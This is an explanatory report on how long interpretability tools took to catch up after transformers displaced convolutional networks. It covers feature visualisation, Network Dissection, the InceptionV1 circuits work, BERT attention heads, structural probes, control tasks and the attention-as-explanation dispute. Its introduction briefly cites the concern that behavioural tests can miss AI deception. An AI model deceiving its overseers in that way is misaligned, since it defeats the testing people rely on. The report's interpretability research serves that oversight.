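# How long interpretability took to catch up after transformers displaced convolutional networks

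## Convolutional networks, transformers and how to time the lag

Interpretability is the study of what a trained neural network represents and computes internally. Developers choose a network's architecture and training procedure, but training sets the weights, the millions or billions of numbers that determine what the network does. Those numbers come with no explanation. Mechanistic interpretability is the part of the field that tries to reverse-engineer the computation and test the resulting account by changing something inside the network and measuring the effect on the output.

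Between 2012 and 2020, researchers learned to interpret parts of convolutional networks (CNNs), then the standard architecture for images. A team based mostly at Google introduced the transformer in 2017 for translating text. It took over language processing within about two years and began to take over image recognition after 2020. Comparable tools for interpreting it came later. The lag is the time from an architecture's publication to the first work that shows a given level of understanding of it.

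The length of the lag matters for safety. In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) use the term "interpretability gap" for the disparity between what models do and what people understand about how they do it. They argue that tests of behaviour cover only a finite set of situations and can miss failures such as deception. If interpretability tools trail each new architecture by years, the newest systems will be poorly understood for a period after every change. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) reports that the vast majority of research to date covers just three model families, including image CNNs. It adds that future frontier models may have other architectures, and that how well existing methods would work on them is an open question.

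### What the layers do

A convolutional layer slides many small filters across an image. At each position, a filter scores how well the patch underneath matches its pattern, producing a map with high scores wherever the pattern occurs. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) compares a 3×3 filter on a single-channel image, which has nine weights however large the image is, with a unit connected to every pixel, which needs 256 weights for an image of only 16×16. Because each filter is the same at every position, shifting the image by two pixels also shifts the map by two pixels. The next layer's filters run over these maps, so edges can combine into curves and curves into circles.

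This layout makes the network easier to interpret, because the weights between two neurons in neighbouring layers form a small grid that can be viewed as a picture. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) examined the 5×5 grid between an early curve detector and a more sophisticated one in InceptionV1, an image classifier. The strong positive weights lay along the shape of the curve.

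A transformer works on a sequence of positions. In a language model, each position holds a token, which is a word or a piece of one, and the network represents it as a vector, a list of numbers. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the architecture. The paper's base model used 512 numbers per position and alternated attention with ordinary layers of neurons.

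An attention head moves information between positions. In the sentence "Maria dropped the glass and it broke", a head at the position of "it" might take most of its input from "glass" and copy over what the network has already worked out about that word. To do this, the head computes three vectors at each position: a query, a key and a value. It multiplies the query at one position with the keys at the others, converts the products into weights that add up to one (the softmax function does this), and outputs the weighted sum of the values:

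$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

Here $Q$, $K$ and $V$ stack the queries, keys and values of all positions, and $d_k$ is the length of a key vector. The original model ran eight heads in parallel in each attention layer, with $d_k = 64$. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) points out that each head does two separable computations, one that determines which positions it reads from and one that determines what information it carries over from them.

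A trained convolutional filter applies the same weights to every image, while an attention head computes new weights between positions for every sentence. This is the important difference for interpretability, because no single grid of weights can show how strongly one position affects another across all inputs.

An MLP layer (short for multilayer perceptron) follows the attention heads and processes each position on its own. It is something like a panel of detectors, with an identical panel at every position: each detector fires on some pattern in the vector and then adds its own fixed contribution to the result. In the original model,

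$$\text{FFN}(x)=\max(0,\,xW_1+b_1)\,W_2+b_2,$$

so the layer expands the 512 numbers to 2,048 neurons, sets the negative ones to zero and compresses the result back to 512. Vaswani and colleagues observed that this amounts to two convolutions with a filter of size 1. The MLP layer is therefore the part of a transformer that most resembles a CNN, and one might expect the older methods to work best there.

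The residual stream connects a transformer's layers. It is a running sum of vectors that every layer reads from and adds to, so later layers receive the total without a record of what each earlier layer contributed. Some CNNs have a similar sum but apply a non-linear function to it along the way. In transformers the sum stays almost entirely linear, and the theory of 2021 and 2022 depended on this.

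### Features, circuits and probes

A feature is a property of the input that a network represents, usually as a direction in its activations (the numbers a layer produces for a given input). A direction is a weighted combination of neurons or, in the simplest case, a single neuron, as with the curve detectors. Barez and colleagues set a stricter condition than most, requiring that a feature's activation both predict that the property is present and affect what the model does.

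Neurons are often polysemantic, meaning that each responds to several unrelated things. One neuron in InceptionV1, for example, responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Olah and colleagues pointed out that this makes the connections between neurons hard to interpret. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five meanings, the single weight between them represents 25 connections, which nobody can examine separately. They suspected that the cause was superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions and the features interfere with each other somewhat. Superposition became a much larger concern with transformers.

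A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections that carries out one identifiable task. In *Zoom In*, the components are features and the connections are the weights between them. For example, detectors for eyes, snout, fur and tongue combine into a detector for a dog's head. In research on transformers, the components are often whole attention heads or MLP layers. Because "circuit" refers to slightly different kinds of object in the two literatures, any comparison of dates between them is inexact.

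A probe is a small classifier, often a logistic regression, that researchers train to read a property, such as whether a word is a noun, from a network's activations. A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but the network may never use it.

### Five milestones

Barez and colleagues arrange interpretability methods on a spectrum from correlational to causal evidence. This report uses five milestones, roughly along that spectrum, to date progress on each architecture. One involves activation patching, which replaces one internal activation with its value from another input to see whether the output changes. Another involves sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which are networks trained to rewrite activations as sums of a few entries from a large dictionary of features.

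| Milestone | What counts as reaching it |
|---|---|
| Read-outs | Researchers extract readable information from a trained network, through images of what excites a neuron, maps of attention or probes; correlation is enough |
| Causal tests | Researchers change or remove something inside the network, for instance by activation patching, and measure the effect on the output |
| A traced circuit | Researchers identify the components behind one task, explain how they work together and check the explanation by intervention |
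| A feature dictionary for a production model | Researchers decompose the activations of a model in public use into a large set of mostly readable features, typically with an SAE |
| Automated tracing of single answers | Software produces, for one given input, a graph of the internal features that led to the output |

The traced circuit has to reproduce a model's behaviour on a task across a whole dataset, whereas the automated trace explains why the model gave one output for one input, and the explanation may apply only to that input. The feature dictionary and the automated trace both come out of work on language models, so they are a less natural fit for an image classifier, which outputs only a single label.

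Choosing other milestones can change the lags a lot. Vaswani and colleagues printed attention patterns in the appendix to their own paper and wrote that individual heads "clearly learn to perform different tasks". If a picture of attention weights counts as a read-out, the first lag for transformers is zero. If a read-out requires evidence that the heads' apparent roles matter to the output, the date is later.

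The definition of a traced circuit is just as flexible. Elhage and colleagues studied transformers with at most two layers and no MLP layers, while GPT-3, which they compared them to, has 96 layers and includes MLPs. The date therefore depends on whether a result on such a small model counts. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) describes a strict proposal to reserve the word "mechanistic" for explanations that cover the complete causal path from input to output, which would exclude most of the early work in the field. The definitions in the table fall between these extremes, and where researchers reached a milestone at different times in toy and full-sized models, both dates are worth recording.

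### Two clocks

In language, the transformer, introduced in 2017, mainly displaced recurrent networks rather than convolutional ones. Vaswani and colleagues described recurrent networks as the established state of the art, with a few convolutional rivals such as ByteNet and ConvS2S. A recurrent network reads a sentence one position at a time, and its hidden state at each position depends on the one before. The transformer processes all positions of a training sentence in parallel, which suits modern hardware. Its larger version scored 28.4 for English-to-German translation on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations. That was more than two points above the best earlier systems, after three and a half days of training on eight graphics processors.

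Language researchers adopted transformers quickly. *Findings of the 2018 conference on machine translation WMT18* describes the entries to a large annual translation contest about sixteen months after the transformer's publication. At least sixteen of the thirty-five teams entered a transformer, though Jadavpur University still used a small recurrent network. According to the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), most state-of-the-art language systems used transformers by 2018, and the transformer's advantage grew as the field turned to pretraining large models on general text. The switch was largely complete by 2019, and *Transformers are Graph Neural Networks* (2025) describes transformers as having replaced recurrent networks across language processing.

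Transformers took longer to spread to images, partly because of the computation required. Attention compares every position with every other, so the computation grows with the square of the number of positions, and a 224×224-pixel image has 50,176. Researchers had tried limiting attention to small neighbourhoods or attaching it to a CNN. In *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) instead cut the image into patches and fed these to a nearly unmodified transformer as if they were words. With patches of 16×16 pixels, the same image becomes a sequence of 196 patches. Earlier work had done the same with 2×2 patches, which restricted it to small images.

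The vision transformer's (ViT's) advantage over CNNs depended on the amount of training data. Trained only on ImageNet, a standard collection of 1.3 million labelled photographs, ViT scored a few percentage points below CNNs of similar size. After pretraining on 303 million images, the largest version reached 88.55% accuracy on ImageNet, against 87.54% for a leading CNN pretrained on the same images. It also needed about a quarter of the computing time.

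The displacement was also incomplete. Liu, Mao and colleagues (2022), in *A ConvNet for the 2020s*, wrote that ViTs "quickly superseded ConvNets" as the leading image classifiers, but that plain ViTs had difficulty with tasks such as object detection. Their own modernised CNN reached 87.8% accuracy on ImageNet and outperformed a prominent transformer at object detection. *Computer Vision and Its Relationship to Cognitive Science* (2026) still describes the replacement as gradual, with some systems combining attention and convolutional filters. October 2020 therefore marks only the start of the change in vision.

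Interpretability researchers did not follow this sequence. Olah and several colleagues published their work on InceptionV1 as the "Circuits thread", a series of articles that ran from March 2020 to April 2021. Members of the group then moved to the AI company Anthropic and, as Saphra and Wiegreffe recount, switched from vision to language in 2021, which changed the architecture and the subject matter at the same time. Elhage and colleagues wrote that the circuits approach "needs to be significantly rethought in the context of language models", and their reasons, which included attention heads and the linear residual stream, concern the architecture. But text also brought its own difficulties. Part of the evidence for the curve detectors came from drawing artificial curves and from rotating photographs until one detector stopped responding and its neighbour started, and words can't be rotated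 by a few degrees in this way.

Natural language processing also already had an interpretability community. Saphra and Wiegreffe date its focused analyses of neural networks to 2016. These were mostly of recurrent models, and the researchers turned to transformers as these spread. They kept studying language, but the models they moved from were recurrent, not convolutional.

The lag should be measured from two starting dates. Counting from June 2017, when the transformer was introduced, shows how long the most widely used kind of model went without each tool, but it mixes the effects of a new architecture with those of a shift from images to language and a partly new set of researchers. Counting from October 2020, when the ViT appeared, gives a closer comparison because both architectures classify photographs, often the same ones. In a CNN every layer has locality built in, whereas a ViT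 has to learn almost all spatial relations between its patches from data. The second measure still doesn't isolate the architecture completely, since anyone who studied a ViT in late 2020 could borrow from three years of work on language transformers. A short lag after the ViT could therefore mean that the architecture was never the main obstacle, or that researchers working on language had already overcome it. A long lag would be stronger evidence that the architecture was an obstacle, unless few people were working on the problem.

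## 2012–2020: how long the tools for convolutional networks took

CNNs date from 1989, but for two decades people used them mainly for tasks such as reading handwritten digits and detecting faces. In 2012 a much larger CNN called AlexNet won the annual ImageNet image-recognition contest with an error rate of 16.4%, compared with 26.1% for the runner-up. Bau (2024), in *A History of Interpretable Machine Learning*, describes this as an earthquake for the field. Engineers now had a strong reason to use networks that nobody had designed to be understandable, so explaining them after training became urgent. This section measures intervals from December 2012, when AlexNet's creators presented their paper.

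### The first pictures

A CNN's first layer was always fairly easy to interpret because its weights connect directly to the red, green and blue values of the pixels, so researchers can display them as small images. The deeper layers connect only to other neurons, so their weights don't correspond to pixel colours. In November 2013, *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus) described a way to trace the deeper layers' activity back to the image.

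Zeiler and Fergus's tool, the deconvnet, runs the network in reverse. They fed in a photograph, chose one activation in a hidden layer, set the others in that layer to zero and passed the result back through reversed versions of the layers to the pixels. Max pooling has no exact reverse because it keeps only the largest value in each small region, so they recorded where each maximum had been and put the values back there.

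The pictures showed corners and edges in the second layer, textures such as mesh in the third, dog faces and birds' legs in the fourth, and whole objects such as keyboards in the fifth. One group of fifth-layer neurons responded to photographs that seemed to have little in common, but the deconvnet pictures showed that the neurons were responding to grass in the background.

Zeiler and Fergus also used the pictures to improve AlexNet. Its first filters covered very fine and very coarse detail but little in between, and they moved across the image in steps of four pixels, which left artefacts in the second layer. Smaller filters and steps of two pixels raised its accuracy. In another experiment they slid a grey square over photographs. When the square hid a Pomeranian's face but left a ball visible, the network's prediction changed to "tennis ball".

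A month later Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, introduced saliency maps for these networks. A saliency map shows which pixels most affect the score $S_c$ that the network gives to a class $c$, such as "dog". Near a given photograph $I_0$, the score behaves approximately like a weighted sum of the pixel values:

$$S_c(I)\approx w^{\top}I+b,\qquad w=\left.\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial I}\right|_{I_0}$$

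Changing a pixel slightly would alter the score a lot if its weight in $w$ is large, whether positive or negative. A single backward pass through the network gives all the weights. Simonyan and colleagues used the maps to locate objects in an ImageNet contest, with an error rate of 46.4%. The winner's error rate was 29.9%, but the Simonyan network had been trained only on image labels, not object locations.

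These tools came quickly because most of the ideas were older than AlexNet. Erhan and colleagues had generated images to excite chosen neurons in 2009, and Zeiler and colleagues had proposed deconvnets for training networks in 2011. The first tools were also fragile. *Striving for Simplicity* (2014) describes a CNN without max pooling, on which the deconvnet produced no sharp, recognisable structure for the higher layers. This small change to the architecture broke a tool that was about a year old, but the same paper supplied a replacement based on gradients.

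### Feature visualisation

Erhan's idea became feature visualisation, which produces an image of what excites a neuron without needing a photograph. It starts from random noise, calculates how each pixel affects the neuron's activation $a$, changes all the pixels slightly in the direction that raises $a$, and repeats:

$$x_{t+1}=x_t+\eta\,\frac{\partial a(x_t)}{\partial x_t}$$

Here $x_t$ is the image after $t$ steps and $\eta$ sets the step size. This is like training, except that the image changes while the weights stay fixed.

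*Feature Visualization* (2017), by Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, shows that searching without constraints for an image that excites a neuron produces fine, meaningless patterns. These excite the neuron strongly but don't occur in real photographs. Pooling and filters that skip pixels seem to be part of the cause. Researchers spent years finding remedies. One is to penalise differences between neighbouring pixels, which suppresses noise but also blurs real edges. Another is to shift, rotate or rescale the image slightly before each step, so that only patterns that survive these changes can build up. A third is to train a second network on natural images and restrict the search to images it can generate. This gives the most realistic results, but makes it unclear which details come from the network under study.

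An image optimised to excite a neuron helps separate what causes the neuron to respond from what merely accompanies that cause in photographs. A single optimised image can still mislead. For one neuron in InceptionV1, it showed eyes and the top of a dog's head. When the researchers generated several images at once and rewarded them for differing, some had no eyes, but all shared a fur texture. Photographs that excited the neuron supported the interpretation that it responded to this texture, including one of a spoon with a fur-like texture and colour.

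### Network Dissection

A person still has to look at each of these images and decide what it depicts. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, automated the labelling. They assembled a collection of images in which people had marked the regions showing each of 1,197 concepts, such as lamps, wheels, wood or the colour red, and measured how well each neuron's active region matched each marked region. ("Neuron" here means one filter applied across the whole image, which they call a unit.)

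For each unit $k$ they first found the activation level $T_k$ that it exceeds at only 0.5% of positions across the collection. They enlarged the unit's activation map to the size of the image and kept the region above $T_k$, called $M_k(x)$ for image $x$. If $L_c(x)$ is the region that people had marked as concept $c$, the score is the overlap of the two regions divided by their combined area, summed over the images:

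$$\text{IoU}_{k,c}=\frac{\sum_x |M_k(x)\cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_x |M_k(x)\cup L_c(x)|}$$

Suppose a unit's active regions cover 1,000,000 pixels in total, lamps cover 500,000, and 100,000 pixels belong to both. The combined area is 1,400,000 pixels, so the score is 100,000 / 1,400,000, or about 0.07. Bau and colleagues counted any unit above 0.04 as a detector, so this one would count as a lamp detector. The threshold is lenient, because two regions of equal size pass it with an overlap of about 8%. Other thresholds changed the number of detectors but not the ranking of the networks.

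They also asked people to judge the units of an AlexNet trained to recognise scenes. Raters saw 15 image patches that strongly excited a unit and decided whether a given phrase described most of them. The second column below gives the units for which raters agreed with an earlier human description. The last column gives the share of those units whose automatic label the raters also accepted.

| Layer | Interpretable units | Share of the layer | Automatic label accepted |
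|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57 of 96 | 59% | 37% |
| 2 | 126 of 256 | 49% | 56% |
| 3 | 247 of 384 | 64% | 54% |
| 4 | 258 of 384 | 67% | 59% |
| 5 | 194 of 256 | 76% | 71% |

Altogether, people could interpret 882 of 1,376 units, or 64%. The automatic labels worked for far fewer, roughly 54% of all units in the last layer and 22% in the first, partly because the collection had few words for simple shapes and textures.

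Bau and colleagues then tested whether individual neurons were more meaningful than random combinations of neurons, which an earlier study had found just as meaningful. They applied a random rotation to the 256 dimensions of the last convolutional layer. This preserves all the layer's information, since the next layer could undo the rotation, but the number of distinct concepts with a detector fell by 80%. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert reported a result between these two in *Feature Visualization*. Random directions often seemed interpretable to them, but less often than single neurons. Both results were encouraging for anyone hoping to interpret a CNN neuron by neuron.

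The method was also easy to apply to different CNNs, because it only requires running the network forwards. Bau and colleagues applied it to four architectures in the same paper. The number of distinct detectors varied, and batch normalisation, a common technique for speeding up training, reduced it considerably.

### Reading a car detector from its weights

Labelling neurons doesn't explain how a network computes anything. *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, Olah's slides for a 2020 tutorial, compared a network to a program full of variables such as "is_wheel", "is_window" and "is_car" whose definitions are missing. Researchers have to find out what each neuron represents before they can read the definitions from the weights, so feature visualisation had to become reliable before anyone could do much with the weights.

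The car detector in a middle layer of InceptionV1 shows how this works. Olah and colleagues identified a neuron that responds to cars and examined the grids of weights that connect it to wheel and window detectors in the layer before. The wheel detectors excite the car neuron when they are active in the lower part of its field of view, and the window detectors do so in the upper part. In symbols, its activation at position $p$ is

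$$\text{car}(p)=\max\Big(0,\;b+\sum_{c}\sum_{d} W_c(d)\,a_c(p+d)\Big),$$

where $c$ runs over the detectors in the previous layer, $a_c$ is the activation of detector $c$, $d$ is an offset such as "two steps down", $W_c(d)$ is the weight at that offset and $b$ is a constant.

For simplicity, suppose the wheel weights are 1 in the bottom row and 0 elsewhere, the window weights are 1 in the top row and 0 elsewhere, and $b$ is 0. A car with a wheel activation of 3 below and a window activation of 2 above gives 5. The same car upside down gives 0. The real neuron has many more inputs, but Voss, Cammarata and colleagues (2021), in *Visualizing Weights*, found the same arrangement when they considered all of them together. For each position in the grid, they generated an image that excites the combination of inputs with high weights there. Across the grid, the images broadly showed windows above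 wheels.

A convolutional layer uses the same filters at every position, so one grid of weights completely describes the connection between two feature detectors. A 5×5 filter connecting a wheel detector to a car detector takes 25 numbers. If a layer with a 14×14 map had separate weights for every pair of positions, the same connection would take 38,416. The positions in the grid also correspond to spatial arrangements people can see, such as wheels being below windows.

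Repetition also helped. Curve detectors come in families that cover different orientations, and their weights rotate with the orientation, so an explanation of one largely explains the rest. In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) used this understanding to build a set of curve detectors by choosing the weights by hand. The artificial neurons responded approximately as the originals did across a range of radii and orientations. This is stronger evidence for their account of the algorithm than a plausible reading of a grid, because neurons built from a wrong account would probably have behaved differently.

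Even in a CNN, the weights that researchers display are often not the raw ones. InceptionV1 compresses many of its layers through a narrow bottleneck, and the researchers usually multiplied together the weights on either side of it, ignoring the non-linear step between them. Voss and colleagues give an example where this is misleading. Some boundary detectors respond to a boundary between fine and coarse texture, regardless of which side the fine texture is on. The two cases cancel in the combined weights, so fine texture appears to have no effect on these neurons even though it has a strong one.

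### What remained unsolved

Superposition appears even in the car circuit. In the layer after the car detector, InceptionV1 has no equally clean car neuron. It spreads the car feature over several neurons that mostly detect dogs, so the method of naming neurons and then reading the weights between them stops working one layer after one of its best examples. Olah and colleagues suggested that this mixing does little harm to the network as long as cars and dogs rarely appear together. They hoped to separate the mixed neurons but had no method for it, and researchers applied sparse autoencoders to InceptionV1 only later.

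Most of the detailed evidence came from this one network, which was about five years old when the Circuits thread began. Olah and colleagues had also seen curve detectors in AlexNet, VGG19 and a residual network, but they said they had only anecdotal evidence that the same features and circuits recur across networks.

The work was also slow. InceptionV1 has about 10,000 neurons, described in Distill, the online journal that published the thread, as few enough for a group effort to tackle. Olah and colleagues wrote of thousands of hours spent studying individual neurons. Even in the first five layers, where the circuits are simplest, researchers had inspected many of the 1,056 neurons for only a few minutes.

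In *Weight Banding*, the thread's last article, Petrov, Voss and colleagues (2021) examined horizontal stripes that run through the weights of the whole final convolutional layer in many CNNs. When they trained networks on photographs turned by 90 degrees, the stripes became vertical. When they removed the averaging step that follows the layer, the stripes disappeared in most of the networks they tried. They acknowledged that the work was small in scale, and doubted that interpretability had yet led to any significant improvement in network design, a goal that early papers such as Zeiler and Fergus's had emphasised.

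### The intervals

| Step | Date | Time since AlexNet |
|---|---|---|
| Deconvnet pictures of hidden layers | November 2013 | 11 months |
| Saliency maps for ImageNet networks | December 2013 | 1 year |
| Automatic labels for neurons | April 2017 | 4 years 4 months |
| Reliable feature visualisation | November 2017 | 4 years 11 months |
| First article of the Circuits thread | March 2020 | 7 years 3 months |
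| Curve detectors rebuilt by hand | January 2021 | 8 years 1 month |
| Last article of the thread | April 2021 | 8 years 4 months |

Read-outs therefore took about a year. The date for causal tests is less clear. In 2013, Zeiler and Fergus measured how much different layers contributed to accuracy. This counts if removing whole layers is enough, but it reveals little about what any particular neuron does. A traced circuit took a little over seven years, or about eight counting to the hand-built reconstruction, though Olah had presented the main ideas in a 2019 talk, shortly before publication. None of this work produced a feature dictionary for a production model or an automated trace of a single answer.

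Other starting points are possible. Amodei's *The Urgency of Interpretability* dates the early, vision-focused era of mechanistic interpretability to 2014–2020, which leaves out the first pictures. Barez and colleagues, however, include Zeiler and Fergus in the field's history. Counting from 1989 would make every interval more than two decades longer, but for most of those extra years there was no large, successful CNN to explain.

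For much of the seven years, the tools for the first step were immature and hardly anyone was attempting the second, so difficulty alone doesn't explain the delay. Olah began trying to explain neurons through their weights only in 2018, about two years before the first circuits were published. Voss and colleagues were surprised by how little attention researchers had paid to weights beyond the first layer, and believed that nobody had previously mapped the weights between hidden layers to meaningful algorithms.

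Interpretability was therefore slow to catch up even before transformers. Although people could view CNN weights as pictures, researchers still took more than seven years to publish a traced circuit in a CNN. A similar delay for transformers would not by itself show that they were harder to interpret.

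## 2017–2020: attention maps and probes in the transformer's first years

Much of the early interpretability work on transformers was about BERT, a language model that Google released in October 2018. Its smaller version has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each. Google trained it on 3.3 billion tokens of English text to fill in hidden words and judge whether one passage followed another. Nobody taught it grammar, so researchers wanted to know how much it had learned.

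Attention gave researchers an easy place to start, because attention weights are numbers between pairs of words and can be drawn as lines across a sentence. The deeper layers of CNNs had nothing comparable, and researchers needed a deconvnet or an optimised image to get even a first picture of them.

### Heads that follow grammar

*What Does BERT Look At?* (Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2019) treated each of BERT's 144 attention heads as a classifier that needs no training. For a given word, the head's prediction is the other word that receives the most attention weight. The paper compared these predictions with *Wall Street Journal* sentences in which annotators had marked which word depends on which. In "she ate the soup", for example, "soup" depends on "ate" as its direct object.

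Position alone is enough to guess some of these relations, since an English article usually comes just before its noun. Clark and colleagues therefore compared each head with a rule that always picks the word at a fixed distance, such as two places to the left.

| Relation | Best head | Best fixed-distance rule |
|---|---|---|
| Determiner and noun | 94.3% | 51.7% |
| Direct object and verb | 86.8% | 40.0% |
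| Possessive and noun | 80.5% | 47.7% |
| Noun modifying another noun | 70.4% | 70.2% |
| Subject and verb | 58.5% | 45.5% |
| All relations together | 34.5% | 26.3% |

Some heads therefore follow one relation closely, but no single head follows grammar as a whole. To measure how much grammatical information the heads hold together, the researchers trained a probe on the attention weights of all 144, along with information about the words. It picked the right governing word 77% of the time. A probe that used only the words and the distances between them was right 58% of the time, and one that used attention from a BERT with mostly random weights was right 30% of the time. Most of the grammatical information in the attention maps must come from training.

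Much of BERT's attention had no linguistic meaning. In layers 6 to 10, more than half of it went to a separator token that marks the end of a passage. The head that connects objects to verbs, for instance, mostly attended to this token when the word was not a noun. Gradients showed that changing the attention to the token would barely affect BERT's output, so the largest weights in these layers were not the most important ones. Clark and colleagues suspected that heads use the token as a way of doing nothing.

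### Removing heads

An attention head can follow grammar without mattering to the output. Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019) tested this a month earlier in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, using transformers that translate from English. They focused on the 48 heads in the encoder, the half of the network that reads the source sentence. To rank the heads, they adapted layer-wise relevance propagation, a method other researchers had designed to find the pixels that matter to an image classifier.

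The highest-ranked heads had three recognisable roles. Some pointed to the neighbouring word at least 90% of the time. Others followed a grammatical relation clearly better than a positional rule did. In every model, one head in the first layer pointed mainly to the rarest words in the sentence.

Voita and colleagues then multiplied the output of each head $i$ by a gate $g_i$, where 1 leaves the head as it is and 0 removes it. They continued training the model with a penalty for open gates:

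$$L = L_{\text{translation}}+\lambda\sum_{i} P(g_i\neq 0)$$

A larger $\lambda$ removes more heads. The gates varied randomly during training, because ordinary training can't optimise a strict on/off choice, but nearly all ended up either open or closed. The researchers froze the decoder, which writes the translation, so that it couldn't take over the work of the missing heads.

On a standard English–Russian dataset, removing 38 of the 48 heads lowered the BLEU score by only 0.15. On film subtitles, removing all but four heads lowered it by 0.25. Pruning removed the heads with recognisable roles last, and a subtitle model with 17 heads left still had heads performing every role.

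This is an imperfect causal test, because the encoder kept training while it lost heads, so the remaining ones could adapt. Voita and colleagues found that as the number of heads fell, some that had attended to neighbouring words began to track grammatical relations as well. The experiment shows which heads a model can learn to do without, but not necessarily what each head originally contributed.

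Later researchers have kept the main finding, that heads specialise and many can be removed. *A Capacity-Based Rationale for Multi-Head Attention* (2025) treats both points as established and offers a theoretical reason for them. *Specialization of softmax attention heads* (2026) finds that about one head per hidden feature is enough in a simplified mathematical model.

### How a probe works

To train a probe, researchers run labelled sentences through a network whose weights they keep fixed. They save each word's vector at one layer and fit the probe to predict the label from it. They then measure the probe's accuracy on sentences they held back.

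Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, used a probe to look for whole parse trees. A parse tree links each word to the word it depends on, and the distance between two words is the number of links between them. In "The chef who ran to the store was out of food", an example from Hewitt's blog post *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes*, "chef" is one link from "was", while "store" is four links away even though it comes right before "was".

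The probe is a matrix $B$ that transforms the word vectors $h_i$ and $h_j$ so that the squared distance between them,

$$d_B(h_i,h_j)^2=\lVert B(h_i-h_j)\rVert^2,$$

comes as close as possible to their distance in the tree. Training adjusts $B$ over all pairs of words in many parsed sentences. For a new sentence, the researchers calculate all the distances and join the words into the tree with the smallest total length.

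On the larger version of BERT, this recovered 82.5% of the links. Linking each word to the next one recovered 48.9%, and the best baseline, a recurrent network with random weights, recovered 59.8%. The transformation needed only about 64 to 128 of the 1,024 dimensions, so the tree takes up a small part of the space.

The same probe recovered 77.0% of the links from ELMo, a recurrent language model. Hewitt and Manning say in a footnote that they developed their hypotheses on recurrent networks and applied them to BERT without modification. A probe needs only a list of vectors, which any of these architectures provides. The method was new for recurrent networks too, so the two years between the transformer and this result aren't evidence that transformers were harder to probe.

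### Why a high score can mislead

A probe can reach a high score by learning the task itself. The word "the" is always a determiner, so a probe that recognises the word will label it correctly even if the network doesn't represent parts of speech. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a way to measure this.

"Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks" (2019) introduced a control task for part-of-speech probes. It gave every word in the vocabulary a random label from the same 45 parts of speech used in the real task, and the word kept that label wherever it occurred. "Cat" might always count as an adverb and "ran" as a plural noun. The network could not have learned these random labels in training, so a probe could predict them only by recognising words and memorising their labels. The paper defined selectivity as a probe's accuracy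 on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 neurons | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 neurons | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes were almost equally accurate on the real task. But the one with 1,000 neurons also learned nearly all the random labels, so its 97.3% accuracy is weak evidence that the network represents parts of speech. Comparisons between layers can mislead in the same way. Probes on ELMo's first layer were 0.6 points more accurate than probes on its second, but 5.4 points less selective. Hewitt and Liang ran these experiments only on ELMo, but the problem affects probes on any architecture.

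Control tasks have problems too. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that they reward pure memorisation and don't resemble language, because they give a word like "love" only one label when in real text it can be a noun or a verb. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probe that uses prompts to extract information from the model. The probe scored 74.48% on the control task, which would make it the least selective of those compared, but another test pointed to the opposite conclusion. This may be because a network's representations can help with random labels after all. Researchers still use control tasks, for example in *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025), and the 2026 survey by Barez and colleagues covers them.

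### The dispute over attention as explanation

By 2019, many researchers were highlighting the words with the largest attention weights as the reasons for a model's prediction. Jain and Wallace (2019) tested this practice in *Attention is not Explanation*, using recurrent networks with one attention layer on top. The layer averages the words' hidden states, weighted by attention, and the network predicts from that average.

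"Attention is not Explanation" (2019) ranked the words in each text by attention weight, then by gradient, which estimates how strongly each word affects the output. On a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation, the two rankings agreed at about 0.37 for film reviews and about 0.1 for newsgroup posts. Agreement rose to about 0.65 on both when a simple network that processes each word separately replaced the recurrent part of the model. A likely reason is that a recurrent network's hidden state at one word also contains information about other words, so a weight on that position isn't a weight on that word alone. A transformer's hidden states also combine information from several words after the first layer.

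In the second test, Jain and Wallace changed the attention weights and left the rest of the network alone. For one negative film review, the network gave a lot of weight to the word "waste" and put the probability of a positive review at 0.01. They found a very different set of weights, concentrated on "was", that gave the same probability. Randomly shuffling the weights typically changed the output by only 0.006. They argued that "waste" and "was" can't both be responsible for the prediction, so highlighting either one is misleading.

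Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the first test but disputed the second. The parts of a network that compute attention weights are trained together with the rest, whereas Jain and Wallace had set the weights from outside, separately for each text. An average film review has 179 tokens and the output is a single number, so it isn't surprising that many different weightings produce the same output. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that a second possible explanation doesn't make the first one false.

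They ran four tests of their own:

- **Equal weights.** On one news dataset, giving every word the same weight lowered the F1 score, a measure of accuracy, only from 0.964 to 0.960. The network hardly needed attention there, so such data can't settle the question. On medical records of diabetes patients the score fell from 0.775 to 0.706.
- **Random starting points.** Retraining the same network from different random starting weights already changed some attention maps a lot, particularly for part of the diabetes data. Large differences between maps are therefore less remarkable than they look.
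- **A trained adversary.** They trained complete networks to match the original predictions while attending to different words. This worked, but for the same change in output the attention maps could not differ as much as Jain and Wallace's results had suggested.
- **Reusing the weights.** They gave the attention weights to a simpler network that processes each word without its context. On film reviews it scored 0.905 with the original weights, 0.863 with equal weights and 0.700 with the adversary's weights.

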